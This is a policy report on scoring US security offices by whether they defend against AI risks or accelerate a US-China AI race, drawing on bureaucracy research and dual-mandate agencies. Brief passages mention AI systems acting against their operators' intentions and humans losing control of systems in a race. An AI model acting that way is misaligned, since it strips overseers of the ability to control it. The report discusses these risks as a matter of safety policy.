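# How to Tell Whether a Security Agency Defends Against AI Risks or Speeds Up an AI Race

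## Why the choice of agency matters, and who the agencies are

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, theft by a hostile state, or a system acting against the intentions of the people who run it. US security agencies have some of what the field needs, so people who work on AI safety look for allies there. These agencies are the military, the intelligence services, and the civilian departments that look after nuclear weapons and control exports. A *safety partner* is an office with which people working to reduce catastrophic AI risk share expertise, staff or political support. An office here means a bureau, centre or command with its own task, not the whole department around it.

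Some of these offices measure success by the thefts they stop and the dangerous flaws they find, while others measure it by the AI tools they deliver to soldiers and analysts and how fast they deliver them. An office judged by its speed of delivery may be competent and friendly to safety researchers and still push the US, or China, to build and deploy AI faster and with less caution. An office that does this is *race-accelerating*, whatever its intentions.

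### What each side wants

Safety researchers may want classified information about threats. Intelligence agencies collect information about which foreign services are trying to break into which laboratories, which a company or university can rarely find out on its own. Testing can also require classified knowledge, such as when judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work.

The main federal testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent institute, NIST, developers often hand over versions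 with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement.

Researchers also want help against theft. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The same sentence of the order also makes it policy to cultivate "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities" (Federal Register, 2026).

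CAISI also lacks the legal authority to forbid anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, does have the power to forbid, and in 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI had only a marginal part in that decision. One department can have both expertise and legal authority with little connection between them, which is a good reason to judge offices rather than departments.

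In return, agencies want people above all. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, promised in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX to bring in "the best and brightest from industry and academia", the War Department reported. Agencies also want access to models and information about the competition. The CAISI release lists a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits of the agreements, so even a testing office gets some measure of where the US stands. An office that can point to safety researchers on its staff probably also has an easier time with Congress and the press, even if no agreement mentions that benefit.

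### Races and the security dilemma

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up development or deployment, and accepts more risk, because it fears that the other will get ahead. This can happen even if neither side wants it, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe (Robert Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978). Inside a country this is seldom a problem, since a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors.

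Such measures are harder to find between states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis called the British half correct. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that they could already seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

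*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. A government that suspects the other side is close to a sudden leap has a strong reason to hurry. The paper identifies three dangers in the resulting race. The US could lose it, fear of being overtaken could turn a crisis, for instance over Taiwan, into war, and both sides could relax their safety practices until humans lose control of the systems.

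Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. Guarding an AI model against theft is mostly defensive, though it also preserves whatever advantage the model gives the country that holds it. A military AI programme that measures success by speed can look to Beijing like preparation for an attack, even if Washington means only to deter one.

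### Does an American lead serve safety?

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether the US should try to stay ahead in AI, and how they judge an agency that speeds up the race depends on their answer.

Some people argue that somebody will build very powerful AI in any case and that making it safe takes time. A developer can more easily stop after a failed safety test if its nearest rival is two years behind rather than a month. On this view, a lead gives the US more time to be careful, so an office that widens the lead can be an ally even if it cares only about winning. Jervis's analysis gives this argument some support. He wrote that states that can survive being cheated have "a margin of time and error" and need not match every weapon a rival builds. His example is the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin was so large that even a Soviet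 lead would not endanger the country, while advocates thought that letting the Russians get the bomb first would make catastrophe all but certain.

The other camp argues that pursuing a lead uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide. Each American advance gives China a reason to speed up, and safety work is easy to cut when everyone is in a hurry. Rendall and colleagues take this view, and add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so an American sprint could provoke the competitor it is meant to beat. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Jervis can be quoted on this side too, since he warned that when a state becomes secure by being stronger than most others, the more vulnerable ones become fearful and arm themselves.

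Much of this depends on China not racing yet. If Beijing did start to race, American restraint alone would achieve much less, and the argument for a lead would be stronger. But a lead helps safety only if the people who hold it are willing to slow down and use the extra time for safety, and what US officials said in the autumn of 2026 mostly suggests they were not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for developers to pace their work on new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, but Trump dismissed the concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. "The risk of not being first is high," Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview that STL.News (2026) relayed. The government's own website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*,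 argues for winning on the grounds that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards, which is a different argument from gaining time for safety.

None of these statements shows what a particular office would do with a bad test result, and the White House also got six companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The two camps can at least agree on offices that protect AI technology from theft. A country gains no time from a lead that a foreign intelligence service can copy, and opponents of racing have little reason to object to good security.

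### Two ways to go wrong

Anyone choosing a partner can make two mistakes, and guarding against one makes the other more likely.

One mistake is to help an office that speeds up the race. Even well-meant work can do this, because making a model more reliable for military use removes a reason for holding it back. In his SpaceX speech, Hegseth named test and evaluation, alongside data sharing and contracting, as areas where barriers now count as "operational risks". A safety specialist who joins a programme on those terms may find that the job is to clear models quickly. Even after the specialist leaves, the office keeps the expertise and credibility they brought.

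The opposite mistake is to shun an office that would have reduced the risk. Somebody who refuses to work with any security agency, or with any office whose documents mention China, will never strengthen a racing programme, but will also stay away from the few places that can test models against classified knowledge. CAISI, one of these places, has less than a third of the staff of its British counterpart, so even a handful of people declining to apply is a noticeable loss. Transformer reports that many nonetheless consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

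The mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A partnership that goes bad leaves behind contracts, press releases and resignations, but there is no such record of a test that never takes place because nobody staffed it. People who judge by visible scandals will therefore probably drift towards refusing too much. Even Rendall and his co-authors, who oppose the race, want the US to make unilateral as well as co-operative efforts to improve AI safety, which seems hard to do without capable offices.

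### The four groups of agencies

**The Pentagon.** The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses AI for combat and for the administration that supports it. Its central AI office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until autumn 2026 and is now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The department created the CDAO in late 2021 from several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included a separate line for autonomy and AI systems for the first time, at $13.4 billion.

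**The intelligence agencies.** The intelligence community is a group of organisations, including the CIA, that collect and analyse secret information under the director of national intelligence. Clayton has held that post since August 2026 and also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI policy. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to both the intelligence community and the Pentagon, so both chains of command can shape its work.

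**The Energy Department** counts as a security agency because it builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It also owns the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which have both weapons scientists and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The scientists can recognise when an AI model gives a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons. The computers also support other work, including the Genesis Mission, a programme intended to "accelerate the speed of scientific discovery" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025).

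**The Commerce Department** is mainly a business department, but two of its offices matter here. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 its name dropped the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot. CAISI has since lost influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls, which limit the advanced chips and other sensitive technology that American companies may sell abroad.

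### "Super Intelligence" and the renamed offices

Two of the new names above come from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress could enact a new definition, and that the order puts no duties on private parties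 and contains no penalties. Even so, Trump has since called people who keep saying "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY".

The new term is awkward because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. In a federal document from after the order, it may mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that sorts invoices. Agencies also changed their existing web pages quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's general page on AI, had its new title by the day after the signing, so an old page can now contain the term even if it didn't when it was published.

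A new name is weak evidence about an office's task. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the Pentagon said existing programmes would continue as before. The AI Safety Institute did change direction when it was renamed in 2025, but we know that from its instructions and its work. The rest of this report keeps the term "AI" and gives an office's old and new names at first mention.

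## Before scoring: choose the office, the evidence and the rule

Two people can read the same documents about an agency and give it opposite scores because they looked at different parts of it, trusted different documents or combined the results differently. It is better to make these choices before looking at any agency, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever method favours the agency one already likes.

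### Judge the office, not the department

A department is too large to judge as a whole because its parts do different work. A single score for the Energy Department, for instance, would cover both its warhead scientists and its civilian researchers.

Official goals don't help much at that level either. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued in *Bureaucracy* that each agency builds its own culture around its *critical tasks*, the work that front-line staff must get right for the agency to deal with its main problem. In a review of the book, a policy consultant who blogs as davekasten explains that outsiders can't simply deduce these tasks from the agency's stated goal. A goal like promoting the "long-range security and well-being of the United States" could justify almost any job.

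Agencies also resist work that clashes with the task they know. Staff at the Social Security Administration liked getting pension cheques out on time, and cheered when their offices extended their hours into nights and weekends. Then they were also given disability benefits to run, which meant deciding whether each applicant qualified. They missed deadlines, and morale collapsed. The FBI didn't want money for narcotics investigations, because drug trafficking can't be solved the way a kidnapping can. An office that exists to get AI tools to soldiers quickly may similarly resist a safety review, even if its leaders sincerely asked for one.

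Morton Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, showed that a decision that looks like a planned attempt to influence another country may be a "shaky compromise" between rival parts of the US government. His idea of *organizational essence* helps explain what each part wants. An agency's essence is what its staff, and especially its dominant group, believe the agency is for.

That group can be small. Danskine (2001), in *Fall of the Fighter Generals*, found that fighter pilots made up 5.3 per cent of US Air Force officers but held 67 per cent of the four-star posts. He argued that such groups strongly influence an organisation's doctrine, budget and choice of programmes. When bomber pilots ran the service after the Second World War, its doctrine concentrated on strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. It shifted towards conventional forces, and so towards the fighter pilots,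 only decades later.

An office's main task is usually the work it sees as its core mission, but not always. Food stamps took up two-thirds of the Agriculture Department's budget, yet the department tried to give up the program. Anyone judging an office should therefore ask both what most of its staff do and which kind of work gets people promoted. If an office has good testers but all its leaders made their careers delivering software, the testers will probably lose the first serious argument.

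Assessing too small a part of an organization can also mislead. In *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the public administration scholar Donald Kettl uses Wilson's distinction between front-line operators, managers and executives to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, staff at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that cold weather could make the seals in the rocket motors fail. A NASA manager rejected the warning, and the top executives ordered the launch without hearing of it. A study of only the staff who gave the warning would have found an admirable attitude to safety, but not why the launch went ahead.

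A workable unit to score is the smallest body with its own task, head, and money or staff. If someone above that body holds the power to act on a bad test result, the score sheet should name that person.

Some agencies do two opposing jobs under one leader. In a dissertation on regulators with several mandates, Carrigan found that separating the groups inside an agency can help it manage unclear or conflicting goals, though it may lose some of the benefit of close contact between them. If an agency has split the people who defend against AI risks from those who use AI, giving each group its own staff and budget, each should get its own score. Otherwise one score has to cover both.

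### Which evidence to trust

Good evidence is hard to fake and hard to reverse. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by these two criteria, strongest first.

| Rank | Evidence | What it takes to change it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statute | A new act of Congress | Broad wording fits many kinds of work |
| 2 | Appropriation (money that Congress votes) | The next budget | A large sum can hide what a small office gets |
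| 3 | Executive order | The president's signature | An order may set aims without supplying money |
| 4 | Performance metric | A decision by the office's superiors | Staff can hit the number and neglect everything else |
| 5 | Procurement clause (a term in a contract) | A new contract or an amendment | It binds one supplier |
| 6 | Conduct | A different choice next time | Outsiders see only part of it |
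| 7 | Mission statement | An edit to a web page | Officials write it for an audience |
| 8 | Speech | Another speech | The speaker wants something from the listeners |

The gap between the top rows and the rest is wide. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department renamed and redirected the AI Safety Institute in 2025 without a vote in Congress. Redirecting the institute would have been much harder if Congress had written its old task into a statute.

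Money and metrics rank high because staff respond to them. Danskine cites Peg Neuhauser, a writer on conflict in organisations, who observed that when managers ask people to cooperate but draw up budgets that reinforce the boundaries between teams, people mostly follow the budget. Metrics can have the same effect. In another of Wilson's examples, workplace safety inspectors concentrated on clear but minor violations that were easy to write up and neglected more serious health hazards that were harder to measure. An AI office that counts the tools it delivers will probably deliver more of them, and work it doesn't count will tend to suffer.

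How highly to rank conduct as evidence is debatable. One could argue for putting it near the top, because blocking a dangerous release is a concrete act. But outsiders mostly see the conduct that an office chooses to publicise, and one director's refusal doesn't bind the next.

Mission statements and speeches come last because they are easy to produce and officials have reasons to slant them. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) includes "Say what will convince, not what you believe" among the rules it attributes to officials. Its example is the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy feared a complete failure, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his assistant Richard Bissell assured him that one was impossible. They told him that the invaders were trained guerrillas who would head for the nearby mountains if the landing failed. In fact,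 fewer than a third had any guerrilla training, a nearly impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains, and nobody had told the invaders' leaders to go there.

Written statements of purpose have a similar problem, because an office may write its mission statement to win funding. Danskine describes how the Air Force often used its doctrine, the official account of how it fights, to justify its side in budget disputes with the other services. In 1948 and 1949 it argued with the Navy over whether to pay for a new bomber or a very large aircraft carrier, and it won partly because it had already used its doctrine to claim the nuclear mission that politicians wanted to fund.

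Words still count as evidence. An official who admits something embarrassing, such as repeated test failures in a tool the office wants to deploy, deserves more belief than one who praises the office. If a phrase from a speech later appears as a target in the office's performance plan, it moves up to the fourth row.

Wilson's point about vague goals is a problem for this ranking, because statutes contain some of the vaguest goals. A statute should rank first only if it gives a task to the particular office, so a general duty to protect the nation shouldn't outrank a specific performance target. This means starting with the highest-ranked evidence about the office itself and moving down the table only when that evidence doesn't settle the question.

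Intelligence offices can classify their metrics, contracts and most of their conduct while their leaders keep giving speeches, so the public may be left with mostly the weakest evidence. The score should still rest on public sources, including statutes, published budget documents, and reports by inspectors general and congressional committees, with a note beside it listing the kinds of evidence that are missing. If a secret document could plausibly change the result, a range such as 0 to 1 is more honest than a single number. When only mission statements and speeches are available, the score is a 1 with a question mark, because that evidence is too weak to support a 0 or a 2.

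Secrecy shouldn't count against an office, since one that catches spies has good reason to hide which spies it has caught. But a private assurance from somebody with a security clearance is still only a claim. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, Dulles and Bissell persuaded Kennedy to keep most State Department and CIA experts out of the discussions, and they took their papers away after each briefing. Hardly anyone who could have caught the errors in the plan got a proper look at it.

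### The 0 to 2 scale

An office gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of three tests: whether its superiors tell it to defend or to deploy capability, whether it measures itself against China, and whether it controls frontier compute, meaning enough AI chips under one controller to train or run the most capable models at scale. A 0 means the evidence points to racing, a 1 means it is mixed, and a 2 means it points to defence.

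A score of 1 can mean that good sources conflict, or that they agree and the office does both things. Recording which applies is useful because new documents might resolve a conflict between sources but won't change the fact that an office does both.

The scale is deliberately coarse. Careful readers could argue about whether an office deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10, and the documents would rarely settle it. They should disagree less often about which end of the scale an office is at.

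A separate column records each office's leverage as high or low. Leverage is the power to change what AI developers or the armed forces do, for example by paying for a programme, refusing a licence or allocating chips. An office without any can neither speed up a race nor slow one. Leverage doesn't count towards the score because it can increase the harm an office does as well as the good. If it earned points, an office that speeds up a race would score better for being powerful.

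### Two ways to combine the scores

One rule is to add the three scores into a total out of 6. An office that is mixed on all three tests gets 3, so a sensible pass mark is 4, which requires an office to lean towards defence overall. The alternative is a veto, which excludes any office that scores 0 on one test, however well it does on the others.

The Model Security Centre, an invented example, is an office inside a defence department. Congress set it up by statute to stop foreign spies from stealing American AI models and funds no other work there, so it gets a 2 on the first test. It has a few chips for trying out break-ins, but far too few to train or run a leading model at scale, so it also gets a 2 on the third test.

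The Centre gets a 0 on the second test because the only headline figure in its annual performance report is the number of months by which American models lead Chinese ones. That metric outranks the mission statement, which doesn't mention China, and the director's speeches about being a shield.

The Centre's total is 4, so it passes if the scores are added, but the veto excludes it. The Centre can stop the government from buying models from a company with poor security, so its leverage is high and the disagreement between the two rules matters.

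Suppose the Centre's staff find a hole in a company's defences that would take three months to repair, and the company wants to release its new model next week. Repairing it first would protect the model but cut three months from the lead in the Centre's report. Someone who trusts the total score expects the staff to insist on the repair, because stopping theft is their job. The case for the veto is that the director has to defend that lead as the headline figure and will find a reason to let the release go ahead.

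Adding the scores makes sense if the three tests are imperfect measures of the same thing, so that two good scores can outweigh a bad one. A veto makes sense if any one of the features is enough to push an office into racing. But a veto requires more accurate scoring, because one misread document can exclude a good partner. If the scores are added, the same mistake may lower the total by only a point or two.

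The two rules give the same verdict on 23 of the 27 possible combinations of scores on the three tests. Three of the other four combinations are a pair of 2s with a 0, like the Centre's, which passes under the total and fails under the veto. The fourth is three 1s, which passes under the veto and fails under the total, so the veto is not always the stricter rule.

Adding up scores is more likely than a veto to let in an office that speeds up the race. The veto is more likely to turn away a useful partner, and that mistake is harder to notice afterwards. A reader might reasonably use the veto only for offices with high leverage, where a single bad feature can do the most damage.

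### Why the scores stop at 31 January 2026

The first scores use only documents dated up to 31 January 2026, and each office's actions after that date provide a check on its score. Danskine similarly used a snapshot of Air Force data as of 30 September 2000 to predict whether fighter pilots would continue to dominate the service.

Without a fixed date, hindsight can bias the score. Someone who knows that an office blocked a release in the summer is likely to notice earlier documents that seem to foreshadow it and overlook the rest. The date also determines what counts as evidence. Hegseth's January speech at SpaceX counts, but only as a speech. CAISI's testing agreements of May 2026 and the executive order of June 2026 came too late to count. An office's conduct before February is ordinary evidence in the sixth row, but its later conduct can't change the first score.

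For web pages, which agencies have been rewriting since the "Super Intelligence" order, only an archived copy from before the date will do.

A cut-off doesn't remove all hindsight, because anyone scoring these offices in late 2026 has already read the news. Giving reasons for each score helps, since readers can then look for documents the scorer overlooked. The check is also weak when an office changes course because Congress or the president gave it new instructions. The January score may then have been right at the time but out of date by the autumn. Anyone relying on a score needs to redo it when the office's instructions change.

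## Test one: is the office told to defend or to field capability?

An office has a *defensive mission* if its superiors measure its success by harm prevented, and a *fielding mission* if they measure it by the capability delivered to users or the speed of delivery. Nearly every security agency, including those that buy missiles, describes its work as defending the country, so this test is based on the tasks the office has to do and the number its head has to report.

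### The four steps

1. List the tasks that laws and orders give to the office itself. Note the source and date of each, and whether money or staff came with it. Leave out the duties of the surrounding department and the ones that every federal agency has, such as answering freedom of information requests.
2. Sort the verbs. Detect, secure, evaluate and deny usually belong to defence, and deploy, integrate and accelerate usually belong to fielding. Always read the verb with its object, because the object can reverse the answer.
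3. Find the metric on which the head of the office reports. Performance plans, budget requests to Congress and testimony are the places to look. If there are several, take the one the head uses when asking for more money.
4. Ask who in the office loses if a deployment slips by three months. Somebody may miss a target, a promotion or part of next year's budget. If that person is the head, the whole office will treat the delay as a failure.

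These invented tasks show how much the object matters:

| Verb | A defensive task | A fielding task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect attempts to copy a model | Detect targets in drone video |
| Secure | Secure model files against theft | Secure early access to new models for troops |
| Evaluate | Evaluate whether a model helps people build weapons | Evaluate which model to buy |
| Deny | Deny a hostile state advanced chips | Deny an enemy the use of its radar |
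| Deploy | Deploy a repair to vulnerable networks | Deploy a planning assistant to every command |
| Accelerate | Accelerate the repair of hospital software | Accelerate the use of AI in combat |

Sometimes one verb covers both missions. Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) cites the statute that requires the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". A scorer should record both tasks. Other verbs can't be classified. In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that merges two offshore regulators, "enhance safety" is easy to classify, but "streamline governance" could mean fewer duplicate forms or fewer inspections. It is better to mark such a verb as unclear than to guess.

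Metrics also need careful reading. The days from buying a tool to first using it and the days from finding a flaw to repairing it both measure speed, but only the repair time measures harm prevented. The Pentagon's speed targets for new AI models measure delivery. A figure for the lead over China belongs in the second test, and counting it here too would penalise the office twice for the same fact.

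The scorer can seldom answer the question about delay directly from documents. An organisation chart may show whether the testers work for the person responsible for delivery. Otherwise, the scorer has to infer the answer from the metric and should mark it as a guess.

An office gets a 2 if most of its tasks are defensive and its head reports harm prevented. It gets a 0 if most of its tasks involve fielding capability and its head reports deliveries. Anything else gets a 1. For example, an office gets a 1 if Congress explicitly gave it a defensive task but its superiors judge it on deliveries, because two good sources then conflict. If the office publishes no metric, a scorer can use the answer about delay to choose between neighbouring scores.

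### Why a fielding mission might worsen a race

Sorting offices this way is useful only if fielding missions make an AI race worse. The argument that they do has several steps, each of which can fail. It starts from the claim that offices pursue what their superiors measure. Superiors who measure delivery speed reward cutting tests, because tests take time. Systems then reach users sooner and with less checking, which gives other developers and states a reason to hurry too.

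### Do offices pursue what their superiors measure?

Biber gives the best reason to think so. He draws on economists who studied a worker with several tasks, some of which the boss can measure better than others. Tasks are *complements* if doing more of one makes the other easier, and *substitutes* if effort on one gets in the way of the other. The worker will neglect a task that is hard to measure and interferes with the tasks the boss can measure. Biber argues that a government agency can do the same, even if it isn't lazy or captured by industry and wants exactly what Congress wants.

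His main case is the Forest Service. Congress passed laws in 1960 and 1976 requiring it to look after wildlife, recreation and soil as well as timber. Timber is easy to count, unlike a valley's beauty or its number of shy birds. The service kept increasing its timber harvest through the 1980s, and in a 1990 survey its employees described it as heavily focused on timber.

Caution is needed here because a metric probably affects the head of an office much more than its engineers. Civil service rules limit both bonuses and dismissals, but Congress and the president can still summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut the budget or remove political appointees. The third step therefore asks about the head.

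The metric also may not be the real cause. Biber acknowledges that congressional appropriators and President Reagan pressed for more timber. If the people who set a metric want the output anyway, rewriting the metric won't change much. This does little harm to scoring, because a metric still shows what superiors want. It matters more to a safety researcher who hopes to reform an office from inside by improving its targets.

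### Does measuring speed reward cutting tests?

If an office is judged by how quickly a tool reaches its users, a test that finds nothing looks like a wasted week, and a test that finds a fault can delay the tool by months. The office then has to trade testing against speed. The Forest Service was similarly reluctant to look for bad news. In the 1970s, wildlife biologists began to worry about how logging old forests affected the spotted owl, but the service was slow to gather information about the bird, and a careful count could hardly have justified more logging.

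But a speed metric's effect on testing depends on when the measurement ends. If an office counts only the tools that people still use a year after delivery, a tool that fails in its second month hurts the figure, so testing helps the office hit its target. Testers can also work alongside developers instead of waiting for a finished product, which shortens the delay. And if a law requires the test, skipping it may do the head of the office more harm than running it. A speed metric is therefore a warning sign rather than proof that the office cuts tests, and it is worth finding out exactly how the metric is defined.

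### Does fielding push others to hurry?

Much of the AI that governments use doesn't worry other countries. A chatbot that sorts invoices for the Pentagon gives China no reason to speed up, however quickly an office delivers it. The argument that fielding AI speeds up a race holds only when a rival would fear the systems or feel obliged to match them, or when the purchases are large enough to persuade developers to release models earlier.

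Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive postures helps show which systems cause fear. Where the two look different, a state that buys attack weapons reveals its intentions. Fortifications are clearly defensive because they can't cross a border. Anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack, although they seem just as defensive because they only work when the enemy comes within range. Egypt relied on air defences to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

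AI is more like an anti-aircraft weapon than a fortress because it can support attack as well as defence. The same model can summarise medical records, search software for vulnerabilities and help to plan a strike, and a foreign government can't tell from outside which of these it is being used for. That government can see the mission and targets that Washington publishes, so a published target for speed can alarm it even if most of the office's projects are harmless.

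### Software flaws and model evaluations

Some of the most useful defensive work produces knowledge that also helps an attacker. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can report it to the maker to fix, or keep quiet and use it to break in. The search is the same either way, so an office's skill at finding flaws, or the number it finds, can't show whether the office defends or attacks.

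What an office does after it finds a software flaw can show whether its job is to defend or to field capability. Once the maker fixes the flaw, it no longer works against anyone who updates the software, so a spy who wants to use it needs the maker not to know. The office therefore has to choose between defence and attack for each flaw. The NSA, which does both kinds of work, faces this choice regularly. A scorer should ask whether the office has to tell the maker, how soon, and who can grant an exception. An office that must report every flaw within a fixed number of days is defensive. If it decides case by case, and the people who want to use the flaw take part in the decision, it should get a 1 at best.

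Evaluations of AI models can likewise support either defense or fielding. A test that finds a model gives good advice on making a pathogen shows the developer where to add safeguards. A test that finds where the model fails shows the developer what to train next, and a ranking of models by hacking skill helps a military buyer choose among them. The use depends on who gets the results and whether a bad result can stop anything. An evaluation works as a safeguard if its results go to people who can delay a release. If they go only to a purchasing team, the office is doing quality control for fielding, whatever the test measured.

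### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 principle of *differential technological development* suggests a more hopeful view of offices that build things. Bostrom argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology but can often influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up the protective ones and slow down the dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Even if the weapon and the vaccine will both exist one day, the world is much safer if the vaccine comes first.

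On this view, an office can field AI tools quickly and still reduce risk. For example, it might deliver tools for repairing hospital software before criminals have equally good tools for attacking it. The table therefore puts some uses of "deploy" and "accelerate" on the defensive side.

The principle assumes that officials can tell the two kinds of technology apart, which is often hard in AI, and that they can advance the protective kind without advancing the other. The best tool for finding and repairing flaws may need the most capable model available, and money spent on building that model speeds up every other use of it. An office also has far more power to speed up its own projects than to slow anyone else's, so in practice officials may apply only the half of the principle that favors acceleration.

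Bostrom thought that work which advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries do it, in which case increasing their superiority is an advantage. An official who assumes the US is the responsible country can use this exception to defend nearly any AI programme. I would score more strictly and count a fielded tool as defensive only if its main users are people who repair or protect something.

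### When one agency has both jobs

An agency has a *dual mandate* when it must both promote or use a technology and guard against its dangers. The US gave agencies dual mandates for nuclear power and offshore oil, and later split both agencies.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety rules were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from one. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and development to a body that later became part of the Energy Department. But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator had kept some of the old promotional outlook.

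The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and oversaw drilling safety. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from the energy firms they regulated and had used drugs and had sex with those firms' staff, according to the Associated Press (2026). In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). By October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

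Juliette Kayyem, who worked on the federal response to the spill, said in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that when leasing and safety are combined, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm". In his 2012 dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Christopher Carrigan tested whether agencies that combine regulation with other work generally perform worse. He compared 144 federal agencies using White House budget office ratings, which scored government programmes out of 100 on how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was about nine and a half points when he compared agencies within the same department and allowed for their funding.

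So mixed agencies do perform worse on average, but they did about equally badly at both jobs, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. If promotion usually crowded out safety, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower. This counts against Biber's theory but may not refute it. The distortion he describes is worst when one job has no measure, and the budget office gave every programme goals and a score. The averages could also hide some agencies that favour promotion and others that favour regulation. And the ratings show whether programmes met their goals, not whether they prevented rare disasters.

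Carrigan also examined the Minerals Management Service in detail and blamed its structure less than Salazar did. The staff who collected revenue worked so separately from the offshore staff that they could hardly have distorted safety decisions. Leasing and safety were much closer together, and the service did favour drilling over safety, but he traced this mainly to political pressure and public opinion. Interior had combined leasing and safety in 1982 because the two agencies that previously shared the work had failed to coordinate it.

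*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) concludes that competing missions can sometimes be better kept together. Carrigan's research doesn't show that splitting an agency improves it, because nobody can observe how the same agency would have performed under the other structure. Splitting looks least promising when the safety staff depend on the other group for information they can't get elsewhere. AI testers often do, since they need access to the models and to the people who will use them.

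Supporters of combined agencies use the same example as Biber. In Government Executive's *Are Mixed Missions Always Evil?* (2010), the columnist Brian Friel argues that two agencies in charge of the same forests could end up in bitter bureaucratic battles. Biber agrees that separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would be silly. He would instead let an outside agency comment on decisions or block them, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. Blocking works better than commenting, but it brings more delay and lawsuits.

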